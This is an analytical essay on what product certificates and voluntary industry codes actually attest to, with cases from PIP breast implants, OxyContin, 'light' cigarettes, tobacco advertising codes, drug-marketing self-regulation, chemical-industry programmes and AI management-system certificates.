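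TÜV Rheinland did not check what was inside the finished implants. The company states in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it "never tested the implants" and certified PIP's quality management system, as the European rules required for this type of device. PIP could then put the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements, on the implants themselves.

From October 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel. The gel was industrial grade and cost one-seventh as much as medical silicone, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017). PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the gel beforehand. They also deleted purchases of it from the computerised records and gave the auditors a full set of documents describing implants made with NuSil gel.

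But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and PIP bought none in 2004, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. If each implant held 300 grams, they needed six tonnes of gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things they looked at.

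TÜV argued in court that the discrepancy was harder to spot than it seems. PIP bought many raw materials, including other NuSil silicones for other products. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much the implants needed, and allow for stock left from earlier years. Complaints gave little warning either. TÜV cited a report by French health authorities that put the cumulative rupture rate for PIP's gel implants at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, similar to other makers' rates, and showed an increase only at the end of 2009.

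The French judges thought a year without a single purchase was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was due. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed it. TÜV's announced audits of sampled records were better suited to catching a careless manufacturer than one that had prepared for the visit.

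The French medical products regulator discovered the substitution when it inspected PIP in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, including fraud against TÜV.

Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received PIP implants, including about 47,000 in the United Kingdom, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2021) puts the total lower, at more than 300,000. Both totals are estimates, and the number of women harmed is less certain. A 2012 UK report found that PIP implants ruptured twice as often as others, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). More than 16,000 women had their implants removed by late 2013, Medical Xpress (2013) reported, but health officials in several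 countries believed that the implants were not toxic and did not raise the risk of breast cancer.

Surgeons had relied on the CE mark. The deputy head of an association of Italian aesthetic doctors complained that they had been "tricked by a product that carried the CE label", according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). After the scandal, journalists still described TÜV's work as a product test. The Cyprus Mail (2021) wrote that TÜV had certified the implants "as safe", and DW called the company a "regulator" in a 2017 headline. The mistake was partly understandable, since TÜV had certified the implant's design as well as PIP's procedures, and the implant carried the mark.

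French and German courts have disagreed over whether TÜV should pay. In 2017 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to test devices, inspect without warning or examine a maker's commercial records, but must act if there is evidence that a device may not comply. DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim that June. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, the last of which had become final by November 2023, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

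In France, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021. The Cour de cassation upheld its liability in May 2023 but quashed part of the Aix ruling. The Aix court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP changed the gel in late 2002 and the court itself thought the auditors should have noticed the problem in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the unresolved questions, and those from several related cases, to the appeal court in Lyon, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

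French courts have continued to award compensation. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024 a French court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them from Britain, and TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal (Implant-Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal*, 2024). The courts differed over how alert an auditor should be, but they did not need to decide whether TÜV had tested the implants, because TÜV maintained that it had not.

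### One sentence on the OxyContin label

Doctors who trusted OxyContin's label had a better reason for their confidence, because a public regulator, rather than the industry, had reviewed the drug itself. OxyContin is a tablet of oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, that releases the drug over about 12 hours. The FDA approved it in December 1995, after its maker, Purdue Pharma, submitted trials of how well it relieved pain. But the FDA also approved a statement on the label, unsupported by those trials, that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

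The belief was plausible because people who misuse opioids often want a sudden rush, and a tablet that releases its dose slowly should give less of one. FDA officials were also reassured by MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which had been sold for years without reports of significant abuse, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Prescription Drugs* (2003). But Purdue had done no clinical studies of how addictive or prone to abuse OxyContin might be, as Patrick Radden Keefe (2017) reported in *The Family That Built an Empire of Pain*.

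The theory also applied only to whole tablets, since anyone who crushed one could get most of the dose at once. Art Van Zee (2009), a doctor who treated addicted patients in rural Virginia, reports in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* that Purdue's own testing in 1995 had extracted 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet. The label warned patients not to crush the tablets because the rapid release could be toxic, but its sentence on abuse did not cover people who would crush them deliberately.

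The original label described addiction as "very rare" when doctors used opioids legitimately for pain. Purdue went further and trained its sales staff to tell doctors that the risk was less than 1%, according to Van Zee. Two studies often cited for low risk had found four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients, and none among about 10,000 people treated for burns. Those studies gave some evidence about short-term treatment for acute pain, but a doctor treating chronic back pain might prescribe opioids every day for years. The label's wording made the sales message sound more official than the evidence justified.

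In 2007 a Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to criminal misbranding charges and agreed to pay about $634 million. The company admitted that some of its supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. The label had said only "is believed to," but they stated as fact that the drug was safer than its competitors.

OxyContin's annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. Van Zee attributes the growth to a large campaign that included generous sales bonuses, coupons for free starter prescriptions and all-expenses-paid conferences for doctors, so it is unknown how much the sentence on the label contributed. The FDA had that sentence removed in July 2001, after more than five years of use, and added its strongest form of warning. The new label also stated that there were no data to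 establish how often patients with chronic pain became addicted.

### What smokers believed about "light" cigarettes

Most smokers had much less information than a doctor with a drug label. Few knew their brand's tar figure, but they could all read the word "light" on the packet, and the companies had based that word on tar figures from a smoking machine.

*Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* (Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues, 2009) reports a national telephone survey, carried out in New Zealand between March 2007 and February 2008, of 1,376 people who smoked or had recently given up. The analysis covered the 1,157 current smokers who named a usual brand, of whom 247 smoked "light" brands and 910 smoked regular brands. Manufacturers had begun to replace words such as "light" and "mild" with colours, so the researchers also counted brands with "blue", "silver" or "gold" in their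 names as light.

| Belief | "Light" smokers | Regular smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Light cigarettes are less harmful | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Smokers of light cigarettes take in less tar | 42.8% | 35.4% |
| Light cigarettes make it easier to quit | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| At least one of these three | 60.4% | 45.0% |
| Light cigarettes are smoother on the throat and chest | 64.8% | 51.0% |

After adjustment for other differences between the groups, smokers of light brands had about twice the odds of holding at least one of the first three beliefs. The gap was clearest for the belief about harm, while the gap for the belief about quitting was small enough that it could be due to chance.

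Many smokers knew part of the reason the machine's figures were misleading. Among smokers of light brands, 58.6% knew that how they puffed could change how much tar and nicotine they took in. Only 24.2% knew that how they held the cigarette could too, for example by blocking the ventilation holes.

Wilson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some smokers use light cigarettes instead of quitting, but their own figures on quitting are less clear.

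| | "Light" smokers | Regular smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever tried to quit | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Planned to quit within six months | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Planned to quit, but later than that | 44.2% | 34.9% |
| Did not plan to quit | 22.2% | 32.2% |

People who smoked light brands were less likely to rule out quitting, but the difference came entirely from those who planned to quit more than six months later. They were also more confident that they would succeed if they tried: 33.4% were at least very sure, compared with 21.5% of smokers of regular brands. These results are consistent with the idea that a light cigarette lets people feel they are on the way to quitting while they put it off. They are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that people who smoke less choose lighter brands, since this group smoked less and felt less addicted.

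The survey compared people by the brand they smoked, and many smokers of regular brands also believed that light cigarettes were safer, so it cannot show whether the belief itself made anyone less likely to quit. It also left out the 12% of respondents who had quit since an earlier health survey, so anyone light cigarettes had helped to quit in that time would be missing from the comparison. The survey does show that the misunderstanding was still common more than forty years after the first official report on smoking and lung cancer, and that smokers of light brands were no further along in quitting than other smokers.

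### Correcting the impression

Wilson and colleagues note that in Britain, an information campaign and a ban on words such as "light" on packets only partly corrected the belief that these cigarettes are less harmful. One reason is that air from the ventilation holes makes the smoke feel smoother, which smokers take as a sign that it is doing less damage.

In *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations* (2025), Brennan, Gascoyne and colleagues tested whether warnings could change how smokers interpret that sensation. In 2022 they randomly assigned 2,544 Australian smokers to four groups. The first, a control group, saw warnings on medicine packets. The second saw new warnings about diseases caused by smoking, and the third saw warnings that explained how manufacturers use ventilated filters, menthol and other additives to make smoke feel smoother or fresher. The fourth saw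 the third group's warnings and a 30-second video in which a smoker inhales rusty barbed wire hidden in cotton wool inside a cigarette.

Participants saw seven warnings at the start and could see them again each day for a week. The researchers then surveyed the 1,414 people who returned. The first two rows below show average scores out of five.

| Outcome after about a week | Control | Disease warnings | Manipulation warnings | Manipulation warnings and video |
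|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that companies alter how smoke feels and tastes | 3.97 | 3.99 | 4.10 | 4.09 |
| Felt angry at or deceived by tobacco companies | 3.00 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Thought about the warnings at least daily | 16.0% | 29.7% | 31.7% | 34.0% |
| Tried to limit their smoking | 60.0% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 64.0% |
| Went without a cigarette despite an urge | 49.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 56.5% |

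The warnings about manipulation raised knowledge slightly and anger somewhat more. They also made smokers more concerned when smoke felt light or smooth, the misleading signal the researchers most wanted to weaken. But there was no clear evidence that these warnings changed how people smoked. Only the ordinary disease warnings reliably increased attempts to cut down, and that increase was not reliably larger than the one in the group that saw the manipulation warnings.

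A week is a short time to change a habit, and only 56% of participants came back for the second survey. The sample was also younger and better educated than Australian smokers in general. Brennan and colleagues cite related research in which knowledge of the industry's methods and anger at the industry predicted later attempts to quit, so the warnings may have effects that this experiment was too short to detect. The evidence so far suggests that people can learn that a reassuring signal was false without changing their behaviour much, at least in the short term.

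### What AI certificates attest

AI companies can now get certificates too. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like the one behind PIP's quality system. To comply, an organisation needs a policy on AI, clear responsibilities, a way to assess the risks and effects of its systems, internal audits, and a procedure for correcting problems. An auditor then checks that the organisation has these arrangements and uses them.

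The standard does not set a maximum level of dangerous ability or a minimum score on any safety test. The Certification Working Group observed that drafts of such standards either deliberately left "responsible" AI undefined or defined it in detail that might not match what governments or society wanted. The standards focused on how an organisation makes decisions and gave no clear direction on whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

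In January 2025 Anthropic announced that an accredited auditor, Schellman, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic has released many models since then. The certificate gives customers some information about how the company is run, but none about whether a particular version of Claude would help someone make a weapon. For that, they would have to look at the evaluations of that version.

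The Certification Working Group considered management-system methods critically important for products that contain "substantial unknowns". No test can cover everything people might ask a chatbot to do, so it helps to know whether its developer would notice a problem and respond. But the group expected some new laws to call for certificates for specific AI systems, and doubted that certifying how a company manages AI would satisfy them. It recommended joint certificates that cover both the company and the product.

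Product certificates are harder to design for AI than for helmets. The Certification Working Group points out that frequent updates change the software, that a model may give different answers to the same question, and that many products use other companies' models, whose training data the buyer cannot examine. A certifier therefore has to decide which version to certify and for what use. Companies already treat some general guidance as a certification standard. The group cites the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as an example, and warns that such guidance may be much less thorough than a document written for certification.

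AIUC-1 comes closer to a product certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification combines a review of the applicant's controls with technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or produce harmful answers. An insurer has reason to want accurate tests because it may have to pay for failures, but a company that sells both certificates and insurance also gains when more agents qualify.

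A business that buys a certified customer-service agent has some evidence about the agent itself. But the certificate covers only that agent with its own instructions, filters and tools, and the same underlying model could behave differently in another product. The tests also focus on risks to businesses and their customers. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 certifies that a model is safe in general, and neither replaces a frontier developer's tests for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

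### Whether labels make people trust AI

Few people will read the standard behind an AI certificate, so its effect on the public depends largely on how they interpret the label. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, using interviews with 12 people and a census-representative survey of 302. In the survey, a label significantly increased both trust in AI and willingness to use it in low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high.

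People may therefore rely on labels most where a misleading label could do the most harm. Judging by the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about the AI's performance.

Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in *In Seal We Trust?*, a preregistered online experiment. Seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but they did raise it among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a seal from an unfamiliar body gives people little reason to change their minds.

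Neither study asked people to choose between systems that had passed audits of different quality, so neither shows that the public can tell a demanding audit from an easy one. The result on seals suggests that many people judge the issuer instead. Judging the issuer is sensible if its reputation reflects the quality of its audits, but TÜV Rheinland was a well-known certifier when it approved PIP's quality system. Participants in the experiment most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but they also understood these seals least.

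## Voluntary codes that delay regulation in tobacco, drugs and chemicals

A voluntary code is a published set of rules that companies adopt without a legal duty to do so. Certificates mainly influence buyers, but a voluntary code can also influence legislators and campaigners, who have less reason to press for a law if they believe the code has dealt with a problem. An industry that offers a voluntary measure first can therefore delay regulation, sometimes for decades.

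A good voluntary code may deliver most of a law's benefits sooner and at less expense, so forestalling the law does not always hurt the public. Codes are dangerous when they achieve much less than people think.

### How a code can end a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) applies an idea from the economics of competition to politics. An established firm can sometimes act in advance to discourage a rival from entering its market. In the paper's model, consumers take the place of the rival, and they enter politics rather than a market. They want stricter rules, but organising a campaign is costly. Companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether a campaign is still worthwhile.

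A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4, so the public would gain 6 overall. If the industry adopts a code worth 6, the public has nothing more to gain from the campaign and drops it. The companies will offer such a code if it costs them less than the law would. In general, if the law is worth B, the campaign costs C and the code is worth V, the campaign ends when

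V ≥ B − C

Campaigns can also fail. If this one has a probability p of success, and the code stays in force after a failure, the condition becomes

V ≥ B − C ÷ p

If a campaign has a 70% chance of success, a code worth about 4.3 is enough to end it. A higher campaign cost also lowers the value the code needs to have. If campaigning cost 8 and success were certain, a code worth 2 would be enough. If it cost more than 10, nobody would campaign and the companies would not need a code.

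The model therefore predicts that companies will restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on American data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Companies cut their releases more where the threat had grown.

In the model, a code that ends a campaign leaves the public no worse off. The code in the example is worth 4 less than the law, but the public saves the 4 it would have spent on campaigning. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, explained the reasoning for general readers in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). If the code proves inadequate, activists can use the resources they saved to press for a law, and they may even win stronger controls by building on what the industry has already done.

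This reassuring result assumes that people know what the code is worth. If they believe it is worth 6 when it is worth 1, they drop the campaign and receive 1 instead of 6.

| Code | Believed value | Real value | Does the public campaign? | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes | 6 |
| Sound | 6 | 6 | No | 6 |
| Weak, and known to be weak | 1 | 1 | Yes | 6 |
| Weak, but believed to be sound | 6 | 1 | No | 1 |

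The weak code in this example does no harm as long as people recognise it as weak. But a weak code is usually cheaper for companies, so they have little reason to write a better one if they can persuade the public that it is sound. People can restart the campaign once they discover the truth, which limits the loss to the years before then. How soon they discover it depends on how easily outsiders can measure what the code has achieved.

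### The Frank Statement

On 15 December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They turned to Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country.

*How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt 2007) describes the firm's advice to the tobacco industry. The firm's founder, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. He and his staff thought it would be shortsighted to attack the researchers personally or simply to assure people that cigarettes were safe. They also had doubts about advertising, because everyone knows that advertisers are self-interested. Scientists were seen as disinterested, so the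 firm decided that the industry should seize control of the science of smoking and health. Hill's staff began looking for scientists who doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had other theories about the cause.

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million people. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a page from the tobacco industry's archived documents, reproduces the text. Tobacco growers' and warehouse associations signed it along with the manufacturers. The signatories said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

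The signatories promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the research, with advice from scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

The Frank Statement set no rules for cigarettes or their advertising, so it was a pledge rather than a code. But it could delay regulation in much the same way as a code, because officials and smokers who believed that impartial scientists were studying the question had a reason to wait for their answer.

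The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was poorly suited to investigate whether smoking caused disease. Its first advisory board included nobody known to favour the view that it did. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that the committee had carried out no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

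In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He considered the animal research extensive but inconclusive. In January 1954, when the Frank Statement appeared, 41% of Americans polled by Gallup said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

It was reasonable to ask for more research in 1954. It became much less reasonable as the evidence accumulated, but the committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, never acknowledged that smoking had been proved to cause cancer. A legal settlement with American states dissolved it in 1998. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (2023) adds that the 2006 racketeering judgment barred the companies from re-creating it in form or function.

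### The Cigarette Advertising Code

The industry faced a more immediate threat after the Surgeon General's report on smoking in January 1964. The FTC quickly proposed compulsory health warnings on packets and in advertisements. In *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis on the industry's response, Larry Pontius (1966) reports that manufacturers shipped 12 billion fewer cigarettes in February than in January. He thought the companies could cope with falling sales and hostile publicity, as they had before. They were more worried about the FTC because it could act quickly by itself, whereas congressmen from tobacco states could hold up a bill.

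At hearings in March, the industry's lawyers argued that only Congress had the authority to impose such rules, and told the FTC that the companies had been working on an advertising code for "some time". Senator Maurine Neuberger called self-regulation "at best fantasy and at worst a dilatory tactic". Nine manufacturers announced their code about six weeks later, after consulting the Justice Department on whether a joint code would break competition law. That May, TIME described it as "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls.

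The code looked strict. Its rules covered every form of advertising, including packets and matchbooks, but most of them left some room.

| The code prohibited | The code still allowed |
|---|---|
| Advertising on programmes and in publications aimed mainly at people under 21 | Advertising on general programmes that young people also watched |
| Claims that smoking is essential to social success or sexual attraction | Attractive, healthy-looking models aged 25 or over |
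| Athletes, and celebrities with special appeal to people under 21 | Other adults enjoying ordinary recreation |
| Health claims without adequate scientific support | Some health claims with a disclaimer, and most references to filters |

An independent administrator, who could not work for a tobacco company or own shares in one, was to enforce these rules. Companies had to submit their advertisements to him in advance, apart from any types he exempted, and his decision was final. He could convene panels of scientists, publicize violations, and charge a company up to $100,000 for each violation. The companies gave the job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey.

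An approved advertisement could carry the words "This advertising conforms to the standards of the Cigarette Advertising Code". Readers might have found that reassuring, although an administrator had approved only the advertisement and the cigarette had not changed.

Outsiders could do little to check Meyner's work. He had to keep companies' draft advertisements and supporting data confidential in most cases, and the code gave nobody else a right to take action over a breach. The maximum penalty for one breach was 0.05% of the industry's annual advertising budget, which TIME put at about $200 million. Membership was voluntary, so a company that disliked his decisions could leave.

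### The code's record

Lorillard left the code within two years. In March 1966 the FTC dropped its objection to advertisements that gave tar and nicotine figures, but Meyner refused to accept the change. Lorillard resigned within about a week of the FTC's decision and began to prepare such advertisements, and American Tobacco soon printed the figures on its Carlton packets. The code was stricter than the government in this dispute, and Meyner's caution looks sensible given how badly the tar figures later misled smokers, but he had no way to stop Lorillard from leaving.

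Pontius compared cigarette advertisements from before and after the code and concluded that the code had failed to change their main thrust. He was writing only two years after the code was announced, too early to judge its long-term effects. Three decades later, Richards, Tye and Fischer found in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (1996) that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions "in the spirit and the letter". The industry had quietly dismantled the enforcement arrangements soon after adopting the code, and left them out of the 1990 revision. Throughout this time, the companies cited the code as evidence that they advertised responsibly and used it to resist local, state and federal controls.

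It is harder to say how much regulation the code prevented. It did not persuade the FTC, which in June 1964 ordered warnings on packets and in advertisements. The following year Congress required a warning on packets only, and barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. Cigarette advertisements did not have to carry a health warning until 1972, eight years after the FTC first ordered it. The delay was not entirely due to the code, because the industry had powerful allies in Congress who would have opposed the FTC anyway, but the code gave them a respectable argument. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the companies meant to show Congress and the public that they wanted to regulate themselves and that the FTC was preventing them.

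The code's failure may eventually have helped its critics. EBSCO traces the later agreement to take cigarette advertising off the air partly to difficulties in interpreting and enforcing the code. A federal ban on radio and television advertising took effect in January 1971. Lyon would expect roughly this outcome once people see that a code is inadequate, except that it took more than six years.

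The tobacco industry continued to use voluntary measures to delay regulation, such as the 1970 agreement to print tar figures in some advertisements. *Harmful Marketing* (2025) describes a campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people and obtained endorsements from doctors and legislators, but used it mainly to reassure politicians that they did not need to act.

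British governments relied for years on voluntary agreements with tobacco companies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a strategic planning document that a major company based in the United Kingdom commissioned or received in 1989. The document shows that tobacco companies knew the agreements were ineffective and promoted them to keep out compulsory rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them. Researchers found that British children were still widely exposed to tobacco marketing after the companies had agreed to restrict it.

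### Codes for marketing medicines

Drug companies promote prescription medicines to doctors, who have limited time to check claims against the research. In 1981 the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Associations, which represents the industry worldwide, adopted a code of marketing practice. Its members had reason to fear that the World Health Organization (WHO) would write one for them. Consumer groups were campaigning against misleading drug promotion in poor countries, and in May 1981 WHO's member states adopted an international code on the marketing of baby milk, so drugs were an obvious next subject.

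WHO never adopted a code for drugs comparable to its baby-milk code. In 1988 it issued ethical criteria for promoting medicines, which have no legal force. The drug industry's own code made it easier for governments to argue that stronger international rules were unnecessary, but it may not have been decisive. The United States had cast the only vote against the baby-milk code, and countries with large drug industries would probably have opposed a strict code for medicines whatever the federation did.

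National trade associations have their own codes, and some run bodies that hear complaints and publish rulings. Researchers can use these rulings to study how well self-regulation works. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012*, examined two countries often held up as models.

| 2004–2012 | Sweden | United Kingdom |
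|---|---|---|
| Cases ruled in breach | 536 | 597 |
| Breaches singled out as particularly serious | 101 | 100 |
| Complaints that came from the regulator's own monitoring | 47% | 0.2% |
| Average charges to companies per year | €447,000 | €765,000 |
| Charges as a share of annual drug sales | 0.014% | 0.0051% |

In each country the self-regulators found more than one breach a week for nine years. Most involved misleading promotion. Some companies had promoted drugs before approval or for unapproved uses. Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach, and seven of them committed more than ten each.

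Companies paid about €140 in charges for breaches per €1 million of sales in Sweden and €51 in Britain. The charges averaged about €7,500 per case in breach in Sweden and €11,500 in Britain. Sums this small would hardly deter a company that expected a misleading campaign to raise its sales noticeably, though bad publicity may have cost it more.

A count of breaches is hard to interpret because it rises both when companies behave worse and when a regulator looks harder. The Swedish body found many of its cases by checking advertisements itself. The British body relied almost entirely on complaints, many of them from rival companies and health professionals, so it probably missed misleading claims that no one reported. A self-regulator that reported no breaches would deserve less trust than either body. The figures do show that the companies often broke their own rules, many of them repeatedly.

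The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade group, can also suspend a member. In March 2023 it suspended the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had paid for weight-management courses for health professionals, which it advertised on LinkedIn. The self-regulators found that these amounted to disguised promotion of its weight-loss drug Saxenda, and that the breaches were serious enough to damage confidence in the industry.

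Suspension from a trade association is embarrassing, and this one showed that the system could act against one of the industry's largest companies. But Novo Nordisk could still sell its medicines in Britain, including the newer weight-loss drug Wegovy, which it launched there six months later. The association issued a revised code in 2024 that changed how its complaints body handles cases. Its members still pay for the system and write its rules, although a government agency has separate legal powers over drug advertising.

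### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A survey by the American chemical industry's trade association found that the public trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power companies. The association feared a wave of public attacks and created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

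Members committed to a set of principles, to codes of practice for health, safety and the environment, and to using certain measures of environmental performance. The programme also included a panel of community advisers. Lyon writes in Regulation that the programme's main aims included regaining society's trust and forestalling "excessive government intervention". Fred Webber, a former president of the association, called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

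American law requires many industrial plants to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Researchers could therefore check the programme's results by comparing members with non-members, without relying on the programme's own claims. The figures may contain errors because the plants supply them, but both groups report under the same rules.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared chemical plants' reported releases from 1987 to 1996 with those expected for each plant's size and type of business, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and some results suggested that members improved more slowly than non-members.

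Pollution fell at members' plants during this period, so the association could truthfully report progress. Without a comparison, a reader might have credited Responsible Care with reductions that other chemical companies were also making. King and Lenox attributed the programme's poor results to its lack of penalties, which meant a company could benefit from the group's improved reputation while doing little itself.

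Members may have differed from non-members in ways that the reports did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a statistical method intended to separate these differences from the effect of taking part. They studied plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounted to roughly four years of that decline. The figure depends on the method's assumptions, but neither of two studies using different methods found that the programme reduced pollution. In separate work, the same two researchers found that it reduced accidents.

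Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut toxic releases when they faced a greater threat of regulation. This can be consistent with the findings above, because a threat can push companies to pollute less whether or not they belong to a programme. Membership without penalties added no measurable reduction in pollution, and it could weaken the threat if politicians took it as a sign that the problem was under control.

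Companies do not always act voluntarily, even when it would save them money. Lyon describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with Dow Chemical at its plant in Midland, Michigan, which cut its toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to try something similar, and all declined. Lyon concluded that cost savings and environmentally minded customers explain only a modest part of what companies do for the environment, and that the chance to influence regulation explains more.

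In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. This made it harder for members to ignore the programme completely, but the certificates set no limit on what a plant could release.

### Voluntary programmes run by governments

Governments also offer voluntary programmes, usually with technical advice and good publicity for companies that take part. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to these programmes when political opposition has made stronger measures, such as a pollution tax, impossible. Officials may instead present them as a cheaper alternative to regulation.

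American climate policy in 1993 fits this account. The Clinton administration proposed several taxes on energy, including one based on carbon content, but gave up by June after fierce opposition. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes for energy efficiency. These programmes came after the taxes were defeated, so they did not cause the defeat.

Voluntary programmes may bring a small improvement now but still make an effective law less likely later. Lyon argues in *Regulation* that if companies expect a subsidised voluntary programme to replace a proposed law that fails, they have more reason to spend money fighting the proposal. They also have less reason to restrain themselves in advance, because they might lose the subsidy by doing so.

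A voluntary programme can also make companies want regulation. President George W. Bush's administration promised that companies which cut their greenhouse gas emissions early would receive credit if compulsory limits ever came into force. The credits would be worth something only if Congress passed such limits, so companies that expected to hold them had a reason to want them passed. Lyon still doubted the scheme, because companies could exaggerate what they would otherwise have emitted or claim credit for cuts they would have made anyway.

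### In defence of codes

Supporters of voluntary codes point out that law is slow. The cigarette companies announced their advertising code within about four months of the Surgeon General's report, and by then they had stopped advertising in college newspapers and handing out samples on campuses. The FTC took eight years to get warnings into cigarette advertisements, and a better rule that was still before Congress or the courts did nothing for people who started smoking in the meantime.

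Codes can also be cheaper and more flexible. Lyon notes that the political process is costly for everyone involved and often produces rigid rules that cost more than necessary to achieve their aims. A company that acts voluntarily can choose its own technology. Self-regulators can also handle matters that would be awkward for a court, such as whether a training course for pharmacists is really an advertisement. Self-regulators in Britain and Sweden identified 1,133 cases of improper drug promotion in nine years. Government agencies might have missed many of these or lacked the staff to pursue them.

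Voluntary action sometimes leads to stricter law. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. Two years later governments agreed to phase them out by 2000, and many people credited DuPont's promise with making that possible. Other companies could no longer convincingly claim that a phase-out was impossible. DuPont also stood to profit, because it was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes. A company with such an advantage may welcome a law that the rest of its industry would resist.

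These are good reasons to let industries write codes but weaker reasons to delay a law. The campus rules of 1964 would have come just as quickly if the FTC's warnings had followed on schedule. The drug rulings are most useful where a public agency can take over if charges of a few thousand euros have no effect.

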